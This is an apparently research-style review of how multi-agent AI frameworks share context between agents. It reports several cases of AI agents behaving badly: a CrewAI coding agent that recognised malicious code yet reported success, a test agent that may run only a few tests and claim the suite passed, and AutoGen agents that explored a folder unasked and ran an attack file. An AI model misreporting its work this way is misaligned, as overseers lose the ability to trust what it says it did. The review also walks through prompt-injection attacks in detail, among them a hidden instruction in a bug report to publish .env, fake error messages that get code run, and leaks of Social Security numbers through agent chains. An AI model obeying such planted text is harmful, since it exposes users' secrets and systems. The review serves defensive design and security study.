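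AutoGen's `AssistantAgent` normally returns a tool's result as its reply without first having its model comment on it, so the reply can contain more than a developer expects. If the triage agent belonged to such a team and called `read_issue`, the stranger's text would go straight to every other member.

Microsoft Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, treats tool results differently. In its handoff workflow, each agent has its own session, and the framework broadcasts user messages and agents' replies to the other agents, but not tool calls or their results. The issue text would therefore stay with the triage agent unless that agent repeated it in a reply. In practice, this keeps a lot of hostile text from the other agents, but it isn't a security boundary, because an attacker can inject an instruction to repeat the text.

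The same framework can also run a workflow as a graph of functions and agents. A function accepts the message types declared in its code, so a developer can put one between two agents and have it pass on only a label. Microsoft has also built label-based checks on data flow for the framework, which work separately from the defaults described here.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) keeps a session with a log of events and a set of shared state values. In ADK's 1.x releases, an agent that takes over receives the session's history, including the full issue text. ADK rewrites the other agents' messages and tool results as background, labeled with each agent's name, so that the new agent's model doesn't treat them as its own actions.

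Setting `include_contents` to `'none'` makes ADK leave out the earlier history but doesn't affect the shared state. A developer can still insert a state value into an agent's instructions with a placeholder such as `{issue_text}`. This can put text that was removed from the history into the instructions, where a model is likely to give it more weight. Similarly, the branches of an ADK parallel workflow have separate conversation histories but share the same state.

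### Briefs and task outputs

In the Claude Agent SDK, a main agent delegates a task to a subagent and gets back its final message. The SDK has no handoff that transfers the conversation. The subagent's model starts with its own instructions, the prompt that the main model wrote for it and, if the application loads them, the project's standing instructions. It receives neither the main agent's conversation nor its tool results. To give the subagent more information, the main model has to include it in the prompt or point to a file that the subagent can open.

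By default, Anthropic restricts what the next model reads more than OpenAI does, but restricts its tools less. An Anthropic subagent inherits all the main agent's tools unless the developer lists the ones it should have. In the OpenAI SDK, an agent that takes over a conversation has only the tools in its own definition.

CrewAI divides work into tasks and assigns each to an agent. When tasks run in sequence, the agent receives its task description and the final outputs of earlier tasks, without the tool calls that produced them. A developer can use the `context` setting to choose which tasks' outputs to include. These outputs are free text by default, so CrewAI restricts which fields pass between agents but not what they contain. A developer can add a schema for a task's output, which helps limit what the output contains if the schema's fields accept only a few fixed values.

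CrewAI agents can also delegate to one another if the developer allows it. The delegating model writes a task and some background for the receiving agent, and the tool's description warns that the receiving agent will have no other context. This warning is useful for getting the work done, but it also encourages a model that has just read a hostile issue to pass on as much of it as possible.

| Framework and feature | Next agent's model receives by default | Override | What tools can still reach |
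|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | The full transcript, including tool results | `input_filter` | The shared run context, through the agent's own tools |
| OpenAI hosted Multi-agent | A task description | More text in the task or a later message | Every tool in the request |
| Google ADK, transfer | The session's history, including tool results | `include_contents='none'` | The shared session state |
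| AutoGen, group chat | All the team's messages | `MessageFilterAgent` | Whatever the agent's own tools can open |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, handoff | User messages and agents' replies, without tool results | A graph workflow with a function between agents | Whatever the agent's own tools can open |
| CrewAI, tasks in sequence | The task description and earlier tasks' outputs | `context` | The agent's own tools, and shared memory if switched on |
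| Claude Agent SDK, subagent | A prompt from the main model | More text in the prompt; `tools` narrows authority | All the main agent's tools, and the same working folder |

### One handoff under two defaults

Suppose a stranger files a bug report about a date that displays incorrectly, and the report contains a hidden instruction to publish the contents of `.env`. The triage agent reads the report with `read_issue` and labels it a bug. A second agent then writes the public reply. The developer wants it to quote source code and publish comments, so it needs `read_file` and `post_comment`.

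In the OpenAI SDK, the developer defines the reply agent with those two tools and registers a handoff. When the triage agent's model calls the handoff tool, the reply agent's model receives the maintainer's original request, the call to `read_issue`, the complete bug report with the hidden instruction intact, the label and a record of the handoff. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the agent can read `.env` and post the contents, because it has both tools the attack requires. It can't alter the project's files because it has no `write_file`.

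In the Claude Agent SDK, the developer defines a reply subagent and, in this example, forgets to list its tools. The main model writes a prompt such as "Reply to issue 214, which reports a wrong date format." The subagent's model therefore starts without the bug report or the hidden instruction. But it can't write a useful reply from one sentence, so it calls `read_issue`, which it has inherited. It then reads the same hostile text as the OpenAI agent, and it has `write_file` as well.

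In the second case, the starting context was much narrower but the possible damage was greater. The developer could reduce the risk by giving the subagent only `post_comment` and having the main agent put the facts it needs into the prompt. The subagent then could not fetch the bug report or open `.env`, though the hidden instruction could still reach it if the main agent copied that instruction into the prompt.

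Under both defaults, the triage agent reads the bug report before anything passes to the reply agent. If the triage agent has the four tools from the original example, the attacker doesn't need the reply agent. Narrowing a handoff protects the agent that receives it, but the triage agent still needs its own limits.

### Agents in different organisations

In all these frameworks, one developer can usually inspect both agents and change what passes between them. That isn't true when one company's agent sends work to another's. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this situation in April 2025 and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

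An organisation that offers an agent through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's name, address and skills and explains how callers should authenticate. Another organisation's agent can then send it a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent opens a task, reports its status, asks for more information if it needs to, and returns the results, which A2A calls artifacts.

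A2A doesn't require either side to reveal its prompts, memory, tools or the steps it took, which A2A's designers call opaque execution. In terms of the four patterns, the remote agent receives a task description plus any files and data the sender attaches. Its scope can grow over time, because messages may carry an identifier that links them to earlier ones, and the remote agent can use what it learned from those.

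Suppose the triage agent traces the date bug to a library that another company maintains, and asks that company's agent for help. The other company would see the question and any attached source code, but not the GitHub token, the conversation history or `.env`, unless the triage agent included them. Once the message is sent, the sender has no technical means of making the recipient delete it or keep it from other agents, so any filter has to run before sending.

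Opacity limits what the sender can check as well. The triage agent's developer can't tell whether the reply came from a careful analysis or from a model that had just read a hostile web page. An attacker can also put an instruction in the Agent Card's description, which an agent's model may read when it chooses which agent to ask. A2A can authenticate the organisation that sent a message, but the receiving agent still has to treat the text as untrusted.

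## Does narrower scope make agents more reliable?

Narrowing what a model reads usually helps when a step needs only a small part of the earlier material, but it does harm when the step depends on decisions the model can no longer see. Evidence supports both effects, but most of the measurements come from 2025 models, and much of the remaining evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

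### Accuracy falls as the input grows

Developers have often judged long context windows by a test called "needle in a haystack", in which a tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Recent models score almost perfectly, but the test is easy because the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence.

For *Context Rot* (2025), researchers at Chroma, which makes retrieval software, ran harder versions of the hidden-sentence test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the question and the hidden sentence the same across eight input lengths and varied only the amount of irrelevant text, so a harder question couldn't explain a drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence answered the question in words different from the question's own.

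The researchers also added distractors, which are sentences on the right topic that give the wrong answer. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might report the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. A triage agent that keeps a whole repository's issues in one thread has many distractors, since ten reports about dates can look very similar.

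Another of Chroma's tests is closer to an agent's work. It used 306 prompts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations. Each model was tested with the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it couldn't work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes because the dates were missing, although the history included them.

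This comparison probably overstates what a developer can gain. The short prompts came from passages that people had marked as relevant, with some manual corrections. A working agent has to find the relevant passages itself, and it will sometimes leave out one it needs.

The 18 models are also more than a year old, and Chroma doesn't explain the decline in a way that would help predict how newer models behave. In January 2026, Anthropic still warned in *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* that quality can degrade as context grows, but said that automatic summarisation lets one agent work for much longer than before. In a customer story published by Anthropic, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes poor output over long contexts as a problem from before "today's frontier models". Neither source gives measurements, and Anthropic sells the models in question.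 The decline may well be smaller now, but we can't tell from these sources by how much.

### Early mistakes stay in the input

A growing transcript can cause problems through its errors as well as its length. A wrong guess in the third turn is still in the input at the fortieth, where the model may treat it as an established fact.

The same thing happens between agents. In a case study from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

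*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models such errors much as epidemiologists model an infection. In the early stages, the spread is approximately:

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists how much each agent has adopted the error at time t, and A records which agents read which others' output. An error passes to a reader at rate β, and agents correct it at rate δ. The identity matrix I carries each agent's existing error forward. The error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of A. This value tends to rise as agents read more of one another's work.

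Suppose five agents have β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. If every agent reads all the others, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 0.4, which is more than δ, and the error grows. If each agent reads only one neighbour in a ring, ρ(A) is 1, so βρ(A) is 0.1, which is less than δ, and the error dies out. In this model, narrower scope between agents contains mistakes. But the number of connections alone doesn't determine whether an error grows, because β can differ between arrangements. In the paper's experiments, errors quickly spread throughout teams with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

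### The four strategies

LangChain groups the ways of managing a context window into four strategies. Each addresses a different failure and can cause one of its own.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Failure it addresses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves information outside the context window | The model loses its plan when code cuts an overlong conversation | The model never looks at the saved note |
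| Select | Puts only the relevant notes, documents or tools in the prompt | Irrelevant material distracts the model | The selection misses something or brings in the wrong item |
| Compress | Summarises or deletes older text | The conversation outgrows the window | The shortened text lacks a detail that a later step needs |
| Isolate | Divides text among agents, state fields or a sandbox | Material from one subtask crowds out another | Separate agents make conflicting choices |

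LangChain's example of writing context is an Anthropic research agent that saves its plan at the start, because the system cuts off any context over 200,000 tokens. For selection, it mentions studies in which retrieving only relevant tool descriptions tripled the accuracy of tool choice. It also describes how ChatGPT once retrieved Simon Willison's location from its memory and added it, unasked, to an image he had requested.

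A single agent can also isolate context. Martin's *Context Engineering for Agents* describes building a research agent whose search results pushed some runs past 500,000 tokens, costing several dollars per run. One version kept bulky report sections in a separate state field and gave the model only the `messages` field on each turn. The code could fetch a section when a step needed it. This is less risky than dividing the work among agents, because one model still makes all the decisions.

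### Cognition's case against splitting the work

Yan (2025), of Cognition, makes the best-known argument for sharing context in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. His example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A main agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misinterprets its task and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

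Sending both subagents the original request doesn't fully solve this. In a real product, the main agent has usually had a long conversation and called several tools before dividing the work, and any detail in that history might affect how a subagent should read its task. Yan's first principle is therefore to share full traces, the whole record of what an agent read and did, instead of individual messages.

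Two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, even if each has the whole history. They might draw the bird and the background in different styles, although neither has misread anything. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. He recommends a single agent with one continuous history by default, and for very long tasks, a separate model that compresses the history into key events and decisions.

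Martin ran into the same problem when he had a team of agents write different sections of one report. The report was sometimes disjointed because the agents didn't communicate while writing.

### Anthropic's case for splitting the work

One day after Yan's post, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a product that does what he advised against. A lead agent plans the research and starts several isolated subagents, which search in parallel. On an internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

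Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On another test, BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Part of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from the multi-agent system using more tokens. Anthropic acknowledges this, and considers separate context windows useful partly because they let a system use more tokens than one window can hold.

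Anthropic's and Cognition's accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave subagents brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write fuller briefs, with an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. It also said that most coding, which is what Cognition's agent does, was a poor fit for multi-agent systems because it offers fewer subtasks that can run in parallel.

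### How both companies revised their advice

By April 2026, Cognition was running several agents together. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this works when only one agent makes changes and the others contribute information or advice. He still sees little real use of teams in which many agents make changes at once.

Cognition's reviewer shows how narrow scope can help. A second agent reviews each change Devin writes and finds two bugs on average, about 58% of them severe. According to Yan, this works best when the reviewer starts with none of Devin's context. Its input is shorter, and because it hasn't read the user's instructions, it can question an insecure design that the user asked for. Devin then uses its fuller history to decide which findings to act on. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, so the only evidence that a clean start works better is his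 own account.

Cognition found broader scope more practical when a cheaper model consulted a stronger one on hard problems. It sent the stronger model a copy of the whole conversation because the cheaper model often couldn't tell which parts mattered. Deep Agents' forked subagents also rely on a full copy of the conversation.

Anthropic became more cautious, and in its January 2026 guidance it recommended starting with one agent and reported that teams of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. It had seen developers spend months building elaborate systems and then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked as well. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

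Anthropic now advises dividing work among agents by the context each task requires. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context includes the reasons for the design. A separate agent can still run the finished tests, since it needs only the code and the criteria for success. Anthropic warns that this second agent may run one or two tests and report success, so its instructions should require the full suite.

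### How often missing information causes failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They studied 150 traces closely to develop MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to Meiklejohn's (2026) summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and the most common failure was repeating a step, at 15.7%.

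*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a percentage breakdown by type and attributes it to its own agents' runs. But its figures for repeated steps and for actions that contradict the agent's reasoning are identical to those Meiklejohn reports for MAST, so they probably come from the MAST data.

On these figures, agents withheld information in 0.8% of failures, lost the conversation history in 2.8% and restarted the conversation in 2.2%, for a total of 5.8%. Including cases in which an agent ignored another's input raises the total to 7.7%. Missing or incorrect verification is much more common, at 17.3%.

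The small share of failures attributed to lost information is weaker evidence for narrow scope than it appears, because the failure types describe an agent's behaviour, which can have several causes. An agent that repeats a step may have lost the record of doing it. An agent that contradicts a decision it never saw might be counted as disobeying the task, a type that accounts for 11.8% of failures.

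*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems studied for MAST also had a shared orchestrator and workspace. The paper studies agents with private context and finds that failing to ask for clarification, which made up 6.8% of failures in the breakdown above, becomes a more acute problem when agents can't see one another's information. The 5.8% figure is better read as a minimum, and it is weak evidence about agents in different organisations.

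### Error growth by architecture

Anthropic's comparison let the team spend more tokens than the single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed that advantage by giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each configuration used either a single agent or one of four kinds of team:

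- Independent agents worked alone, and the system combined their results.
- Centralised agents reported to a coordinator.
- Decentralised agents communicated directly with one another.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and direct communication.

Independent agents had the narrowest scope, because none of them read another's work. Errors couldn't spread between them, yet these teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator in a centralised team, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

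This helps explain why *From Spark to Fire* found that errors spread quickly through a hub. A coordinator sees every agent's work and can spread either a correction or a mistake, depending largely on whether it checks what it receives. The frequent verification failures in MAST suggest that many systems don't check well.

The effect on performance varied greatly by task. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of the problem. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better on web browsing. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step constrained the next. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%.

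Missing information only partly explains the planning losses. Under a fixed token budget, each agent in a team gets fewer tokens and uses some of them on messages to other agents. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at ranking arrangements, and it predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

### Pipelines that read only declared inputs

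A developer who knows in advance what each step needs can narrow scope without leaving the choice to a model. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026) tested this idea in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, a workshop paper at the database conference VLDB. Each stage of their pipeline reads only the earlier results it declares, as with LangGraph's input types. Code checks the stage's output against a schema before saving it, and if the check fails, only that stage runs again.

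Asthana and colleagues tested their design on two tasks. The first task was to find the cause of a failure in a payment service, using logs and other records. Five stages sorted the logs, classified anomalies, identified the cause, planned a remedy and wrote a report. Only the first stage read the raw logs. The second task was to fix three related bugs in a small Python program, in four stages. They compared their design with a single prompt, and with a fixed pipeline that has the same stages but, after a failure, reruns the failed stage and every later one. They ran each version ten times with GPT-4, an old model by 2026. To measure how much work recovery took, they removed a required field from one stage's output.

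| | Single prompt | Fixed pipeline | Declared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment failure: tokens in a normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Payment failure: tokens to recover | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Python bugs: tokens in a normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Python bugs: tokens to recover | 703 | 933 | 460 |
| Correct results on both tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Declared inputs reduced the tokens needed to recover from a failed stage, but the experiment couldn't show an improvement in accuracy because every version was always correct. The saving was also small compared with the extra tokens used in a normal run. On the payment task, declared inputs used 1,812 more tokens per run than a single prompt and saved 468 each time a stage failed. They would break even at about four failures per run, but the pipelines' natural rate was about one failure in ten runs.

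The experiment also doesn't test the problem Chroma measured. Asthana and colleagues describe an input of 84,000 records, but a 904-token prompt can't hold that many, so even the single prompt must have worked from a small extract. The better argument for their design is that people can see where a run went wrong. When the anomaly classifier produced invalid output, the schema check showed which stage had failed. A reviewer can correct a small record at that point and resume the run, instead of searching for the mistake in the final report.

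### What a summary leaves out

Developers can't always declare inputs in advance, and long-running agents often rely on summaries. A summary can be accurate and still cause a failure. Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to fix the date bug, and adds: "Leave the `migrations` folder alone, because the release team has frozen it until Friday." The agent reads forty files, and the conversation becomes too long. A model condenses it to this:

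> The maintainer wants the date bug fixed. The cause is an outdated date format in `src/dates.py`. Two tests currently fail because of it.

Every sentence is true. The agent then searches for other uses of the outdated format, finds one in `migrations/0042.py`, and changes it with `write_file`. The edit looks like a sensible part of the task, given the text the agent now has.

The model had to predict what later steps would need when it wrote the summary. No file in the `migrations` folder had come up yet, so there was little to indicate that the warning would matter. Yan calls this kind of compression "hard to get right", and Cognition trained a smaller model for it. Deep Agents keeps the original conversation in a searchable file, but that helps only if the agent detects that something may be missing.

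Constraints are safer when they are kept out of the text that gets summarised. Code could save the maintainer's restrictions in their own state field and add them to every prompt. For a rule this simple, `write_file` could reject any path in the frozen folder, which would enforce the rule even if the summary omitted it. Similarly, the lead agent may lose details when it retells subagents' results, which Anthropic considers another reason to have subagents save their work to files.

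### Which tasks suit narrow scope

Narrow scope suits tasks that produce a lot of text but need only a short answer. In Anthropic's example, a support agent needs an order's status. Looking up the order adds more than 2,000 tokens to the conversation, while a separate agent can return only the 50 to 100 that matter. Anthropic recommends isolation when a subtask generates over 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and the developer can clearly define what to extract. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) gives a programming example, in which a subagent traces how an existing service handles authentication so that the search doesn't fill the main agent's context window. Narrow scope also suits independent research questions and reviews of finished work.

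Shared context suits tasks in which one choice limits the next, such as planning, writing a single document or changing several connected files. A developer can't list in advance everything each step will need, because some of it depends on decisions the agent hasn't made yet. Sharing the full history is then usually worth the longer prompt, unless the history is so long that the model fails to use the decisions in it.

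The triage agent does both kinds of work. To classify an issue, it needs the issue's text and the list of labels, so each issue can have its own context. To fix the date bug, it should keep the maintainer's instructions, its diagnosis and its edits in one history. A reviewer with a fresh context can then read the finished change, and the agent that made it can judge the reviewer's objections against the maintainer's instructions.

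## What security failures follow when steps share context?

Sharing context between steps can let an attacker borrow authority when one step reads hostile text and a step with more authority acts on it. It can also spread private data when a step passes on details that the next step doesn't need, which often happens in ordinary runs with no attacker.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) holds that a document can supply facts for a decision without gaining the power to approve an action, and that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to someone else. These distinctions apply to each failure, and a shared transcript makes them hard to keep because it puts everything into the same text.

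### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file in that folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

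In an agent workflow, the deputy is a step with tools. The triage agent has permission to edit the project's files, but a stranger who files an issue does not. If the stranger's text leads the agent to edit a file, the stranger has used the agent's permission.

This can happen with one agent. When there are several, the agent that acts may read only another agent's report of the stranger's text, and nothing in the report marks which parts came from the stranger.

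### False error reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this on AutoGen, CrewAI and a third open-source framework, MetaGPT. In their simplest attack, a user asks a team of agents to show the contents of a file. The file contains a fake permission error, which says the file will open only if it is run as a program. The agent that reads the file can't run programs, but it passes the text to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The orchestrator mistakes the text for a status report and tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

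The main experiment used a web page that led the agents to such a file. Triedman and colleagues ran each combination of settings ten times with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The attack succeeded in 45% of runs on MetaGPT, 53% on CrewAI and 58% to 64% on AutoGen, depending on the type of orchestration. These averages are approximate, since AutoGen's rates for the individual models average 67% to 77%. Success also varied widely by model. On MetaGPT, the attack worked 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

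Three older prompt-injection templates almost never worked on the same teams. When a user asked directly for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed it. A developer who tested only those cases might have concluded that the system was safe. The comparison partly reflects wording, though, because the older templates were generic. A plausible error message might also work better than those templates against a single agent.

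The attack worked through status reports. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content an agent produces, from metadata such as error messages and progress reports, which an orchestrator uses to choose the next step. A framework can't discard these reports because agents need to respond to errors to be useful. The attack also worked on AutoGen teams that take turns in a fixed order, where no orchestrator chooses the next agent, so fooling an orchestrator isn't the only way it can succeed.

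The agents passed on warnings less reliably than they passed on the attack. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, and the code-running agent ran it.

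In one case, a user asked a team of AutoGen agents to describe a harmless file. The agents' tools could reach the whole folder that held it. Without being told to, the agents explored the folder, opened an attack file stored there and ran it.

### A leak through three agents

Triedman and colleagues mostly kept the frameworks' default settings. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) added a standard safeguard, a check of the user's permissions before giving access to private data.

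The basic system has an orchestrator and two specialist agents. The SQL agent turns questions into database queries, and the notification agent sends emails. Neither specialist has any information about the other. The SQL agent can open a table of private employee records only if the current user has permission to see it, so an attacker without that permission can't get the records by asking for them.

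An attacker plants text in a public table and waits for a privileged user to ask something harmless, such as which department Mark works in. The SQL agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, retrieves employees' Social Security numbers from the private table, and adds a request to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes this request to the notification agent, which emails the numbers to the attacker.

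Naik and colleagues tried ten attacks on five models. Each attack had one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that an outsider could write without it. With five harmless questions, three sizes of database and ten repeats, this came to 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the right numbers reached the right address.

Every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. Because one attack out of many was enough to count a model as vulnerable, this result shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

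The access control worked as designed, because the user was entitled to see the records, but it couldn't check whether the query served the user's purpose or the attacker's. The specialists' narrow scope didn't prevent the leak either. The notification agent never accessed the database, but the orchestrator passed it both the private records and the attacker's request.

### Which messages carry the influence

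The SQL agent's reply mattered most in that attack because the orchestrator had no other way to learn what the database contained. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is for risk to be concentrated in a few connections between agents. They corrupted messages, usually on one connection at a time, and counted an attack as successful if a correct final answer became wrong. Across eight team layouts and five open-weight models, the most dangerous 20% of connections accounted, on average, for more than half of the successful attacks.

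The MESA method finds these connections without running any attacks. It ranks connections by six properties of the layout, such as whether a connection is the only route between two agents, and by two tests on clean runs. One test removes the connection, and the other replaces its messages with filler. A large drop in accuracy means the workflow depends on what the connection carries.

In customer-service tasks, the top tenth of connections in this ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth. The ranking also worked on LangGraph. When Li and colleagues put a detector on the top fifth of connections, it stopped 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. About two thirds of the attacks still succeeded, so the ranking can help decide where to place limited monitoring, but it does not provide a security boundary.

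Withholding the hostile text from later agents reduces its influence but doesn't eliminate it. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), a small, coordinated set of genuine comments from the social network Threads shifted the judgement of the agent that read them, and a mirrored set shifted it the other way. The shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs when later agents couldn't read the comments, and by less when every agent could.

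Nearly half the shift therefore remained after isolation, presumably because the later agents still read the first agent's conclusion. A filter for hidden commands would be little help here, because an ordinary opinion can cause the shift.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

The best current models resist simple injections much better than the models in most of these studies. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports how eight agents responded to one fixed attack text in up to three kinds of task. The attack's success rate never exceeded 2.6% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, but ranged from 19.3% to 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A workflow that mixes models may therefore be only as resistant as the weakest model that reads untrusted text.

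Testing with a fixed injection text also understates what a persistent attacker can do. In the same paper, moving an injection from a random location to one the researchers had ranked as promising raised its success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% in one test and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another.

An agent that resists attacks when tested alone may still be vulnerable in a team. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) finds that multi-agent orchestration increases the risk and reverses some safety trends from single-agent tests. But in a smaller study, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from a group chat mostly failed, and when one agent did reveal it, the other two didn't repeat it.

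That study also tested a root agent with subagents, built with Google's ADK and the A2A protocol. One attack failed in all five trials, but repeating the same prompt up to 15 times made it succeed in three out of five. An attacker can easily repeat a prompt to a triage agent by filing as many issues as they like.

Checks between agents can reduce the risk. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four architectural defences together reduced this to 4.2%. An attacker who can retry may still succeed.

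### Attacks on real products

The closest real case to the triage agent is the reported attack through Cline's issue-triage agent in February 2026. If the AI Incident Database's account is right, someone who was only allowed to file an issue caused a release that should have required a maintainer's permission.

Naik and colleagues cite an earlier case involving Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. A security researcher known as wunderwuzzi reported hijacking the agent within days of its release in October 2024, making it run harmful system commands and download suspicious files. The attack required no handoff because the same agent read untrusted pages and could run commands.

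### Private data in internal messages

Agents can overshare without being given any hostile text. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives an example from healthcare. A scheduling agent's appointment confirmation contained nothing it shouldn't have, but when the agent delegated a check to another agent, its message included the patient's complete medical record.

AgentLeak is a benchmark of 1,000 such scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, and the task requires about three of them. A run counts as a leak in a channel if any other field appears there. The main experiment used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and produced 4,979 usable runs. In each, a coordinator worked with one other agent, and a single agent did the same task for comparison.

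The benchmark covers seven channels, but El Yagoubi and colleagues measured only three of them at full scale:

| Channel | Share of runs with a leak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | All 4,979 runs |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | All 4,979 runs |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | All 4,979 runs |
| Inputs to tools | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |
| Outputs from tools | No large-scale rate | A case study |
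| System logs | Higher than for tool inputs | 100 scenarios per model |
| Saved files and records | No large-scale rate | A case study |

Messages between agents leaked more often than final answers with every model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leak rate was 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final answers; with GPT-4o, the rates were 76.8% and 17.2%. Dividing the work did reduce leaks in final answers, since a single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final answers. But the two-agent system leaked in 68.9% of runs when internal channels were also counted.

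The benchmark also has 32 classes of attack in six families. Six classes target the prompt, six plant text in tools or documents, five target memory, eight exploit coordination between agents, five target the model's reasoning, and two disguise data to avoid detection. In the runs where El Yagoubi and colleagues measured attacks, the attacks extracted at least one sensitive field 79.9% of the time.

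We can learn little from that figure about the harm the attacks added. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute some of the difference between their experiments to attacks, but these rates don't support that explanation. Most of the leakage seems to come from agents passing on more than the task requires.

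"Leak" also has a strict meaning here, which includes unnecessary sharing between trusted agents at the same company. Sending an agent a medical record it doesn't need breaks a data minimisation rule, even though the record may never reach an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that every extra copy creates another chance for the record to be exposed by an attacker or through careless logging.

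### Why checking the final answer misses these failures

In 41.7% of all AgentLeak runs, an internal channel leaked information but the final answer did not. These were about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere, so an auditor who read only final answers would have missed most of them. The paper's abstract describes the 41.7% as a share of violations, but it is a share of all runs.

A filter on final answers can't prevent leaks between agents because it runs after they have exchanged messages. In a separate set of scenarios, such a filter reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks in final answers to 19%, but internal leaks fell only to 29%.

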